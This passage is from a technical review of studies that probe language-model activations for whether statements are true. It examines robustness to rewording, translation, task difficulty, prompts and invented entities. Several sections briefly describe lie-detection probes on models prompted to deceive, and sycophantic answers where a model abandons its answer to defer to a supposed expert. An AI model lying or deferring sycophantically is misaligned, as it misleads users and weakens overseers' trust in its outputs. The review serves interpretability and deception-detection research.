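2. It uses the model under study to compute the perplexity of every sentence on the list.
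3. It drops the fact unless the true statement is in the most plausible tenth of the list. This is a rough check that the model has learned the fact.
4. It keeps the false candidates whose perplexity is less than 1.1 times that of the true statement.
5. It gives each remaining candidate a weight of e^(−x), where x runs from 0 for the most plausible sentence on the full list to 1 for the least plausible.
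6. It takes the ten candidates with the highest weights, narrows them to the smallest group that holds 90% of the probability, and draws one at random.

The weights make little difference, and the selection depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. Suppose the list has 40 sentences with perplexities from 45 to 145, and the true sentence has a perplexity of 50. The true sentence has to be among the four most plausible, and false candidates with perplexities below 55 stay in. Their x values are between 0 and 0.1, so their weights are between 1 and e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90, and each is nearly equally likely to be drawn.

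The new false statements are more believable. For example, the false symbol for tantalum (Ta) changed from Cs to Tm. But the method may reintroduce a wording leak, because the models favoured certain values regardless of the subject. Servedio and colleagues noticed this but report no wording-only baseline for the new set.

The table gives accuracies for Azaria and Mitchell's type of classifier, a small neural network, at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. The training data never included the test topic.

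| Topic | Original statements | Harder statements, trained on original | Harder statements, trained on harder | Number of harder statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 674 |
| Inventions | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 336 |
| Elements | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 118 |
| Animals | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 116 |
| Companies | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 326 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 | |

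The average falls by nine points, but this isn't a cost of uniform wording, because the frames are the same in both sets. It mainly reflects the loss of easy false statements. The animals, with their flying zebra, lose 20 points, while the cities lose only three. (With 116 animal statements, chance alone could move that score by about nine points either way.)

The remaining accuracy is evidence that the probes detect more than plausibility. In the harder set, false statements often have lower perplexity than true ones, so a classifier that detected only plausibility could not reach 0.74. Training on the harder statements helped slightly at layer 16, but the original training set, which has more than three times as many statements, did as well or better at the other four layers.

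### Sentences that the model wrote

Azaria and Mitchell had already tested their classifiers on freer wording. They gave OPT-6.7b a true statement from outside their dataset and had it write the next sentence. Three people judged the results, which left 245 factual statements. Servedio and colleagues repeated the test with these scores:

| Layer of OPT-6.7b | Accuracy, table-built dataset | Accuracy, model-written | Accuracy, model-written, adjusted cut-off | AUROC, model-written |
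|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 28 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Last | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

At the last layer, the classifiers did as well on free text as on the table-built dataset, and considerably better once Servedio and colleagues used some labelled examples to choose a better cut-off. The best cut-off was about 0.89 instead of 0.5, which suggests that the change of wording raised the scores of both true and false sentences. At layer 20, the best layer for the table-built dataset, accuracy was eleven points lower on free text before the adjustment and four points lower after it. A researcher who chose the layer and cut-off on table-built statements would therefore have underestimated the probe on natural ones. With only 245 statements, each accuracy is uncertain by about six points.

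A second new dataset gave much worse results. Servedio and colleagues asked each model quiz questions from TriviaQA ten times each, prompting it to answer in full sentences. GPT-4o mini judged the answers against the official ones. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, assuming that it had learned these facts but tended to get them wrong. Average probe accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B was 0.59, and the researchers conclude that current probes are inadequate for realistic text.

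The classifiers behind that figure were trained on trivia answers, with one quiz website at a time held out for testing, so the figure doesn't measure how training on sentence frames affects accuracy. For that comparison, the appendix reports results for classifiers trained on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. For Llama 2 7B, their accuracies at layer 16 were roughly 0.56 to 0.65 on individual websites. For OPT-6.7b, their best average was 0.577, compared with 0.583 for classifiers trained on trivia answers.

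Training on the original statements even worked better for classifying statements written in answer to questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, classifiers trained on the original statements averaged 0.56 over five topics, compared with 0.53 for those trained on the other SQuAD topics. So training on uniform sentences made scores almost no worse in these tests, but all of the classifiers did badly.

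The choice of questions is a more likely cause. OPT-6.7b wrote both the 245 sentences and the trivia answers without fixed wording. The main difference is that the trivia set leaves out every question the model reliably gets right or wrong. A model that is right half of the time may encode the fact but sometimes output a wrong answer, as Servedio and colleagues assume, or its answers may be guesses, in which case its activations contain little for a probe to detect. Errors by the automatic judge would lower the scores further.

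*Probing the Geometry of Truth* has a more favourable result on TriviaQA, without this selection. The researchers trained a linear probe on simple statements from six topics, most of them table-built, and used it to filter 20 sampled answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B. Of all the answers, 55.29% were correct. The probe accepted 80.26% of them, and 64.06% of the accepted answers were correct. The share of all correct answers that it kept was therefore

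0.8026 × 0.6406 / 0.5529 ≈ 93%,

and by the same calculation it removed about 35% of the wrong ones.

This is a useful filter, but the test has a weakness. If a model answers some questions almost always correctly and others almost never, a probe can remove wrong answers by detecting which questions are hard, without detecting whether any individual answer is true. Servedio and colleagues' selection avoids this problem because every question has about as many right answers as wrong ones. Together, the two results suggest that probes trained on simple statements are still somewhat useful on model-written answers, but don't show how much of that usefulness comes from detecting truth.

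### Retraining probes on altered sentences

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether true and false statements remain separable when the sentences become strange. They altered Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three question-answering datasets by adding one to five typing errors, inserting stray punctuation, negating the sentences, moving clauses into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or machine-translating the text into French or Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on each altered set, so a low score can't come from a probe that learned the old wording. They interpret a low score as a weakness in the model's representation.

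For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AUROC on the unaltered table-built dataset was at least 0.96. The table shows the results for the small neural network probe.

| Change | Average perplexity | AUROC after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, punctuation, word order | Rises | Falls roughly in proportion |
| Translation | No measurable rise | Falls more sharply |
| Negation | No change | No change |

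Retraining matters for negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on them, but a retrained probe separates true from false as well as before.

Haller and colleagues summarise the losses with the slope of a line fitted through AUROC and average perplexity. On the table-built dataset, the slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two kinds of probe, and −0.64 for a method that asks the model whether a statement is correct and reads off the probability of its answer. They describe the slopes as standardized, but the steepest in the study is −5.30, and a slope standardized in both variables equals the correlation, which can't go below −1. The slopes can rank models and methods, but it is hard to say how many points of AUROC they represent.

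Slopes are also hard to compare between models. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a slope of −1.53 with the neural network probe, which seems to conflict with the finding that probes transfer better in larger models. However, perplexity may rise less on misspelt sentences in a model that predicts text well, and the same loss of AUROC would then produce a steeper slope. When Haller and colleagues asked the models directly, the 70B model had a gentler slope than the 8B one (−0.37 against −0.64). A slope can also be flat because AUROC has little room to fall. For this reason, they left the smallest Llama model, whose AUROC started at 0.59, out of their comparison of sizes.

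Some of the alterations probably also change the facts. "Tantalum has the symbol Ta." has 27 characters, and two of them are the symbol. If five errors fall on random positions, the chance that at least one hits the symbol is

1 − (22 × 21) / (27 × 26) ≈ 34%.

The damaged symbol may be meaningless or may belong to another element, and then we shouldn't expect any model to agree with the label. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer using the unaltered statements and kept it for the altered ones. Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer differs from task to task, so a probe at a later layer might still separate true from false among the altered statements. The study by Haller and colleagues shows that separability at a fixed layer drops when text becomes odd, but the damaged symbols and the choice of layer may explain part of the drop.

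### Holding the facts fixed across languages

A good translation changes nearly all of a statement's wording but none of its facts. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested translated claims and found a smaller loss than Haller and colleagues did. It gave eight models the same 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages and asked for a verdict on each. Linear probes on the models' activations had an average AUROC of 0.910 outside English, only 0.026 lower than in English. The models' own verdicts reached 0.823 outside English.

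The gap was starkest in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Its verdicts on Arabic claims had an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than guessing, while a probe on its activations for the same claims reached 0.871. The activations evidently encode much information about truth that the verdicts don't reflect.

Ahmad and colleagues think that truth lies along different directions in different languages, and that the last stage of the model mainly uses the English direction. To test this, they shifted and rotated the activations for each language to match those for the same claims in English. A rotation doesn't change the distances between activations, so it can't add information about truth. With this correction at up to three layers, the score for the Arabic verdicts rose from 0.523 to 0.841, and the average gap between English and the other languages shrank by 75%.

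A truth probe trained in English could fail the way the model's own verdict did. Suppose true and false claims sit at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) in English but at (0, 2) and (0, −2) in another language. An English probe with the weights (1, 0) gives every claim in the second language a score of 0, although a probe trained on that language would separate them perfectly. Researchers who tested only the English probe might conclude that the model doesn't represent truth in the second language. They would miss the failure to transfer if they tested only the new probe.

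Ahmad and colleagues may have reached a different result from Haller and colleagues for several reasons. They took their statements from an existing multilingual dataset, whereas Haller and colleagues used machine translation. They also used different models, asked them for a verdict, and read the activation where the answer begins. Still, their result makes it unlikely that a change of language always destroys the representation of truth.

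### A fixed probe on the same facts in other words

Two 2026 experiments changed the wording within English and kept the probe fixed. Both used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but their results suggest opposite conclusions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) put phrases such as "To be precise," in front of the answers. A probe for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.998 on its original training answers and 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. The drop is small, and some of it may come from the new questions. But the test is mild, because the answer stays intact at the end, where the probe's input activation is usually taken.

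*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses (2026)* reports a far larger drop after rewording 106 held-out questions. The AUROC of a fixed direction used to separate honest from dishonest models' activations fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59. Replacing a few words lowered it about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. Larger changes should have lowered it more if the direction had been gradually losing the meaning, so it may have depended on the exact questions instead. These models had been trained on wrong answers, so the result is more a warning about near-perfect scores than a measurement of ordinary truth probes.

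Neither experiment used table-built statements. A direct test would express the same pairs of cities and countries in perhaps twenty sentence frames, train a probe on one frame, and test it on new cities in the other nineteen. Retraining the probe on each frame would show how much of any drop in accuracy comes from the model's representation. Haller and colleagues avoided natural paraphrases because they are difficult to generate automatically without changing the meaning. This is less of an obstacle with a table, because a person can write twenty frames by hand and a program can fill them.

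### Does more varied training data give better probes?

The strongest case for variety comes from *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), whose datasets differ in much more than wording. The researchers collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, from trivia to summarisation. They trained probes for Llama 2 7B chat on 41 of these and tested them on the other eight, which belonged to three kinds of task absent from training.

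| Method | Average accuracy on the eight test datasets |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression trained on TruthfulQA only | 54% |
| Difference in means trained on TruthfulQA only | 51% |
| Logistic regression trained on 41 datasets | 69% |
| Difference in means trained on 41 datasets | 70% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 65% |

The probes trained on TruthfulQA, whose questions and answers are in natural language, reached 82% and 77% on TruthfulQA itself but were hardly better than guessing elsewhere, so natural wording alone doesn't make a probe general. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added more kinds of task. The number of examples mattered much less, and ten per dataset worked about as well as 800.

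The calculation used earlier for negation can be extended to explain this. Suppose that truth moves activations along one shared axis in every dataset, by a·t, where t is 1 for true and −1 for false. In each dataset, a second feature also happens to match truth and moves activations by b·t along an axis of its own. A difference-in-means probe trained on n datasets in equal parts then has the direction

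(a, b/n, b/n, …, b/n),

with one entry of b/n per dataset. The cosine of its angle with the truth axis is

a / √(a² + b²/n).

With a = 1 and b = 2, this is 0.45 for one dataset, 0.71 for four and 0.95 for 41. Once there are enough examples to estimate the averages, adding more from the same datasets doesn't change it.

The calculation also shows when adding datasets doesn't help. If the same misleading feature accompanies truth in all of them, its entry stays at b no matter how many there are. A probe trained on a hundred affirmative frames about different topics could still learn to detect association, and one negated frame would do more to prevent this than the hundredth affirmative one. Liu and colleagues' collection may have such a shared feature, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong answers for many of the datasets and a probe could have learned to recognise its style. That can't fully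 explain the results, since difference in means also reached 83% on science questions and 73% on story endings, where the wrong answers come with the dataset.

The advantage of probing over asking the model varied widely. The difference-in-means probe reached 77% for Mistral 7B, against 59% for asking, but was only about one point better for Llama 2 13B chat. These are small models from 2023, and the gap could be different in current ones.

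More recent results are mixed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which examines Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on one kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on several other types of truth, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, so a single direction can work for all of them. Unlike Liu and colleagues' main test, however, this result doesn't show that the probe would work on a kind of statement absent from training.

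Two studies of lie detection found little or no benefit from more varied training data. *Did you lie? (2026)* trained one probe on short facts from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, using prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive, and another on more varied examples. Across 31 models, the median accuracy, averaged over honest and deceptive answers, was 0.84 with the short facts and 0.81 with the varied examples. For Qwen 3.5 27B, the varied examples lowered accuracy from 0.95 to 0.82. *Telling FIBS (2026)* held the number of training examples fixed and found that adding families of scenarios gave a clear gain in only 16 of 108 comparisons.

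These results don't necessarily contradict those of Liu and colleagues. Scenarios that all involve deception may share most of their misleading features, whereas summaries and trivia answers have fewer in common. The probes also have different purposes, since a model can recognise a false statement without lying.

Training a probe on data that more closely resembles the test data doesn't guarantee a better probe either. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tests probes on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Probes trained on simple factual statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. One likely reason is that Llama-3.1-8B has learned most of the simple facts but not many of the MMLU answers. A researcher who replaces easy statements with natural but difficult ones may therefore lose more from facts the model hasn't learned than they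 gain from the wording.

Natural text also lets a classifier guess labels from wording. *Judging by the Cover (2026)* describes a classifier that labels 69% of TruthfulQA answers correctly using only six surface features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without the negation count, it still labels 63% correctly. Most of the table-built datasets passed Garg's wording-only test. Writing more sentence frames for the same table adds variety without making the labels guessable from wording, because every new frame can contain the same balanced set of true and false pairs.

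## What do controlled changes to the facts, the task or the prompt show?

A program can change one part of a statement and leave the rest alone, so researchers have varied how many steps it takes to judge a statement, what text surrounds it, and which facts it is about. As with reworded sentences, retraining the probe after such a change helps to show whether the truth direction has moved or the model never computed whether the statement is true.

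### From one fact to counting

Poulis and colleagues kept to facts about cities but made the statements harder to judge. They also wrote sums with one, two or three operations, with false answers off by at most 10. The table shows where in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, if anywhere, a probe trained on each task begins to work well.

| Task | Example | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle |
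| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle |
| Two facts | It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: [five cities] | Late |
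| Counting over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: [six cities] | Late |
| One to three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late |

At layer 12, where probes for single facts are already almost perfect, a probe for one-operation sums has an AUROC of only about 0.65. This is expected, since a model can't represent whether "37 + 15 = 52" is correct before it has computed the sum. A researcher who chose a layer using city statements could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent whether arithmetic statements are true.

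The two-city task behaves differently from the other counting tasks. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" is true if both cities are in France, so the model can check two facts without counting. Truth becomes readable at about the same depth as for the "both" statements, and Poulis and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses this shortcut. When they tried longer lists, the AUROC fell from about 1 to about 0.8 with three cities and very little further with four.

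A limit of linear probes could explain why the drop comes at three cities. Suppose an activation holds one number per city, which is 1 if the city is in the named country and 0 if it isn't. With two cities, a probe can add the numbers and label the statement true if the total is above 1.5. With three cities, it would have to accept a total of 2 but reject 1 and 3, which no weighted sum with a single cut-off can do. The probe would then work only if the model had already compared the count with the stated number.

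Probes also transfer poorly to harder tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on the two-city task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city task, while a probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82. The first probe falls 0.43 short of a perfect score. Failed transfer accounts for 0.25 of this gap, and the other 0.18 remains even after retraining, so it reflects how poorly the activations separate true from false statements.

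Probes may transfer poorly to harder arithmetic because the model hasn't worked out whether the sums are correct. A probe trained on two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones. But when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct, even a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59. The model has to work out each sum while reading it, without writing down intermediate results. Poulis and colleagues didn't record the models' own answers, so it's unclear whether the model failed to compute the verdict or computed it without encoding it linearly. Running the probes only on statements that the model judges correctly would help separate these explanations. Harder statements are also longer, which the researchers mention as a possible confounder.

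A probe trained on the easiest arithmetic, sums with one operation, did transfer, with an average AUROC of 0.96 on the tasks with one fact, a negated fact and two facts. This resembles the earlier transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words, which was in an older model. Arithmetic and geography can therefore share a truth direction in this model if the sums are easy enough.

### Instructing the model to judge

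In these experiments, the model processed each statement on its own. Poulis and colleagues repeated them with "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and took the activation at the colon. For facts about one or two cities, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. Differently worded instructions gave similar directions.

A right angle between two directions doesn't prove that one probe fails where the other works. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses a different measure of similarity, which takes into account how the test activations vary:

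similarity = (u · Σv) / √((u · Σu) × (v · Σv))

Here u and v are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 0.09) / (100 + 0.09) ≈ 0.998, because the axis on which their weights differ hardly affects any score.

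The weighted measure almost perfectly predicted how well probes transferred between datasets (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). This is less surprising than it seems, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, so a high value means the probes rank those statements similarly. The result is still a good reason not to rely on ordinary cosines.

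Poulis and colleagues' transfer tests are therefore better evidence than their angles. Probes trained on plain statements often did worse when the prompt included the instruction. For single facts, accuracy dropped sharply but only in certain layers, while for the counting tasks it dropped a lot in every layer. For sums, accuracy fell somewhat but didn't collapse.

When the researchers trained and tested probes with the same instruction, transfer from arithmetic to city facts improved. The average AUROC rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes trained on one-operation sums, and from a weak score to 0.96 for those trained on two operations. Transfer to the counting tasks stayed poor. The two Gemma models improved mainly in transfer from counting to simple facts, so the effect of an instruction depends on the model family.

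Several control prompts narrow down the cause:

- Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference to the directions.
- Keeping the question but dropping "Answer" gave directions close to those for plain statements.
- Replacing the question with "Read the following sentence." or with nonsense, but keeping "Answer:", changed the directions less than a real question did and didn't improve transfer.

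The full effect therefore seems to need both a question about correctness and a cue to answer it. This may be because the activation at "Answer:" encodes the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to output. All the tasks share these answers, so a probe for the upcoming answer would transfer well between them. The improved transfer would then show that the model represents its upcoming answers in a common form across tasks, but not that it represents truth in a common form when it isn't asked to judge correctness. Comparing the probes' outputs with the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" would test this explanation.

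### Text before the statement

According to Poulis and colleagues, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten and colleagues, 2024) showed that adding a premise before a statement can shift a probe's verdict on it. This shift may be appropriate. If the premise is that all the apples in a shop are red, a reader should doubt the statement that an apple from the shop is green. A probe that responds to the premise is detecting more than associations stored during training. But labels taken from a table of facts ignore the premise, so they can't show whether the shift was appropriate.

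*How Context Shapes Truth* measures how far context rotates the truth direction, using fact-checks, film synopses, legal texts and synthetic passages rather than table-built statements. For each statement, the researchers told the model to write one completion supporting it and one refuting it, both with and without a relevant passage. They subtracted the activation before the false completion from the activation before the true one, and measured the angle between the differences obtained with and without the passage.

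In all four models, the two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and became much more alike in the middle layers, though the angle between them never reached zero. In the Llama and Mistral models, they started to converge around layer 9 and were closest near layer 15. In the two smaller models, they were closest between layers 20 and 25. The near-right angles in early layers probably mean little, because probes distinguished true from false statements poorly there. Context also generally moved the true and false activations further apart.

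Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the direction more than passages that agreed with it. In three of the four models, the angle for contradictory passages grew again in later layers. The researchers suggest that the model is still processing the conflict there. However, the contradictory passages averaged 82 words and the agreeing ones 51, so length could explain part of the difference. Each subtraction also captures the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, which doesn't cancel out within a single statement, so the angles reflect a mixture of truth and agreement.

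*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a cleaner test of the prompt, using Azaria and Mitchell's table-built statements. Llama 3.3 70B was told to pretend to be a dishonest person. The model is expected to make false statements in this role, so the true ones were counted as lies. On these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth regardless of the role would have an AUROC near 0, and a probe that tracked what the role called for would have one near 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, so they didn't consistently track either. The model had the same facts available under both prompts, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

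### Invented cities, drugs and words

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad changed the facts by adding statements that no model could have learned to classify as true or false. A program learned which letters tend to follow each other in real city names and generated 500 new names. They removed names that matched real places in GeoNames or a Google search, which left 219. They made up countries, drugs, diseases and ordinary nouns in similar ways. The real entries came from GeoNames, the drug database DrugBank and the dictionary service WordsAPI.

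| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Drug indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

About 55% of the statements are for training, 20% for calibration and 25% for testing, with each pair of names kept in one group.

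The label "neither" is open to dispute. On one reading, a statement that places a nonexistent city in a country is false, so a probe that classifies it as false is correct. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead label a statement "neither" if the model's training supports neither it nor its negation.

An ordinary truth probe has only two labels, so the researchers added an option to abstain when a statement's score was unusual for both the true and the false calibration statements. For a probe that separates the two groups well, these scores form a band in the middle of the scale. If the probe measured how strongly the model supports a statement, statements about invented cities should have scored within that band. But with a difference-in-means probe at layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, most scored outside it, and the probe labelled them true or false instead of abstaining.

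This can happen even if the probe has found a good truth direction. Suppose that true statements sit at (2, 0), false ones at (−2, 0) and invented ones at (−2, 5). A probe trained only on the true and false statements has the weights (1, 0), because those statements don't vary along the second axis. It therefore gives invented statements the same score as false ones.

The three-way method trains one classifier for each label (true, false and "neither") to separate statements with that label from all others, then converts the classifiers' scores into three probabilities. It uses every token, not just the last, which may not carry the clearest signal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad score the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for random ones.

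The last three columns of the table below show the three-way probe's scores without abstention, averaged over 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The two columns before them give reference scores for two hypothetical probes, calculated from the dataset sizes. One probe labels every real entry correctly but splits the invented ones evenly between true and false. The other identifies every invented entry but labels the rest true or false at random.

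| Test set | Perfect on real entries, never "neither" | Recognises invented entries, guesses the rest | Trained on cities | Trained on drugs | Trained on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Drugs | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Words | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

On cities, the three-way probe scores far higher than any probe without the third label could. When trained on cities and tested on words, it scores 0.63, but recognising invented words and guessing the rest would give 0.55. Much of this transfer could therefore come from telling real words from invented ones, rather than true statements from false ones. Of the three training sets, cities gives the worst transfer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that probes may overfit to such a specialised dataset, which could also affect other studies that train on cities alone.

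A classifier may also be able to identify "neither" statements from their wording. The 876 affirmative statements about 219 invented cities use each city about four times, paired with different countries. The rule about pairs doesn't keep all four statements in the same group. If the pairs are divided at random, an invented city in the test set has about a 91% chance (1 − 0.45³) of also appearing in the training set. A classifier could memorise the city's name, or learn that any statement naming a real country isn't "neither". A wording-only baseline would show how much this matters.

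The low scores on drugs may instead come from facts that a model never learned. For example, a small model may not have learned the true statement that PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumours. "Neither" would then accurately describe what the model represents, but it would count as an error. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier studies for the same problem, treating labels about the world as labels for what a model has learned. Their use of invented names reduces the problem but doesn't remove it for obscure real entries.

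They also conclude that truth and falsehood aren't opposites in these models, because the directions of the "true" and "false" classifiers aren't exactly opposite. But their method could produce this result even if truth and falsehood were perfect opposites. If true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and the same number of invented ones at (0, 3), the average true activation minus the average of all the others is (1.5, −1.5). For false statements, the same calculation gives (−1.5, −1.5). True and false statements differ along a single axis, but these directions are at right angles because the invented statements tilt both.

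The results for the three-way method were more mixed when the researchers added the directions to the model's activations. They measured how much more each direction changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random ending.

| Direction | Effect at the stronger dose (95% interval) | Significant cases out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.16 (0.12–0.19) | 24 |
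| Bürger and colleagues' classifier | 0.41 (0.33–0.49) | 40 |
| Three-way method, "true" | 0.44 (0.36–0.52) | 41 |

The three-way direction clearly outperforms difference in means, but Bürger and colleagues' classifier, which was not trained on invented entries, performs about as well as the three-way direction. The measure also does not account for the sign of the effect, so a direction that made correct endings less likely would score as well as one that made them more likely.

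### Does a verdict survive other statements?

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* uses these datasets to test whether a model's support for a statement persists when the statement is combined with others. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad first ran three-way probes on 12 models with up to 72 billion parameters and treated the statements that a probe labelled true as the model's beliefs. They then combined each belief P with every statement x that the probe had not labelled false, in the frame "Given x, P." The stability of a belief is the share of these combinations in which its probability of being true stays above the lowest probability that the probe gave to any of the model's beliefs.

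Typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for words and 0.71 for drugs. In the typical model, a belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements tended to be unusually stable or unstable across models, so the rest of the variation wasn't just noise.

This may measure the probe rather than the model. The researchers trained a second probe on the combined sentences, with labels from a three-valued logic in which "Given x, P" has the same truth value as P unless x is false. A perfect probe would therefore rate almost every true belief as completely stable, and a score below 1 would mostly reflect the second probe's errors. Those errors could come from a fragile representation, but also from an obscure fact or an awkward sentence. The agreement between models doesn't settle this, because all the models were tested on the same sentences,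 and the researchers acknowledge that the measurement itself could cause shared patterns.

They also ran a test without the combined sentences, pairing beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. A simulated user challenged the model's verdict on each belief three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the model's confidence changed more for the less stable belief. The typical difference was only one to three percentage points, and in 24 of the 36 combinations the 95% interval included zero. Stability therefore seems to be related to how a model behaves under pressure, but not closely enough to predict its response to a particular challenge.

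### General and specific directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a model has many truth directions at once, which could explain why probes transfer to some datasets but not others. Some directions work for every kind of statement, some for a few kinds and some for only one. As with truth and polarity, a probe trained on one dataset finds a mixture of these directions and can fail on other datasets.

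The tests mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of these statements, so they lack the fixed wording of table-built data. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic answers, where the model drops its original answer to a science or maths question because a supposed expert prefers another.

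The difficulty of the questions may partly explain this failure. An answer counts as a lie if it differs from the model's first answer, but that first answer may have been a guess. If so, there is no clear reason to expect the model to represent its new answer as false. A probe trained on the sycophantic answers does separate them from honest ones, with an AUROC above 0.95, but it could be detecting deference to the user.

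In the 70B model, probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction reached 0.74 on sycophantic answers before chat training, but only 0.62 after it. The questions were of the same kind both times, so difficulty doesn't easily explain the drop. The change suggests that chat training moved the representation of sycophantic answers away from that of other falsehoods.

To look for directions of different generality, the researchers trained a probe on all the datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what was left. The first five directions all worked across the datasets. The first was least accurate on logic, at 85%. After removing these and the directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, the researchers trained probes on one dataset at a time. These probes were still accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others.

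The shared directions are the stronger evidence, because a feature that separates true from false in logic, fiction and insider trading is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset. The directions that work for only one topic could be such quirks. Gemini wrote both the true and the false statements, so any pattern peculiar to its false statements about fiction would give a probe a direction that works only for fiction. The researchers acknowledge that the generated statements may contain such patterns. Statements built from tables would allow a stricter test, because a program can put the same names in true and false statements for every topic. If a direction still worked for only one topic, it would be more likely to come from how the model represents that topic.

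## Can well-known facts separate truth from common belief?

It is true that Tokyo is in Japan, and nearly everyone with an opinion believes it. A quick search confirms it, and a capable language model classifies it as true. In a table of such facts, labeling the rows by any of these properties would produce the same labels, so a probe trained on the table could be tracking any of them. The first two statements below are typical of the cities dataset, and the other three show how a statement can have some of these properties without the others.

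| Statement | True | Widely believed | A search confirms it | The model accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baghdad is in China. | No | No | No | No |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | No | By many people | No | No |
| Tiztoutine is in Morocco. | Yes | No, few have heard of it | Yes | Not the model that placed it in Niger |
| Julius Caesar died with exactly 28 teeth. | Unknown | No | No | No |

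Training a probe uses only the activations and the labels. If truth and common belief give every row the same label, training a probe for either one produces the same weights, whether there are 1,496 statements or a million. The data can separate the two properties only if it includes rows where their labels differ.

Adding negated statements doesn't separate truth from common belief, although it does remove the link between truth and association. "The city of Baghdad is not in China" is both true and widely believed, so "not" reverses the truth label and the belief label together.

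Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because their statements are uncontroversial, they "cannot disambiguate truth from closely related features" such as being commonly believed or verifiable. They also do not try to separate truth from what educated people believe. They do claim to separate truth from how likely a statement is to appear in training data, and their negated statements support that claim.

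### Why careful labelling creates the problem

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the problem comes from training with labels at all. A probe learns to predict the label, which matches the truth only if the researcher labelled every statement correctly. The researcher therefore has to leave out statements such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". Informed people agree on the statements that remain, and many other properties coincide with truth in such a set. Their examples include "true and can be easily verified online", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". A researcher can rule out some of these properties with better data, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a dataset that ruled out all of them would be impossible to label correctly.

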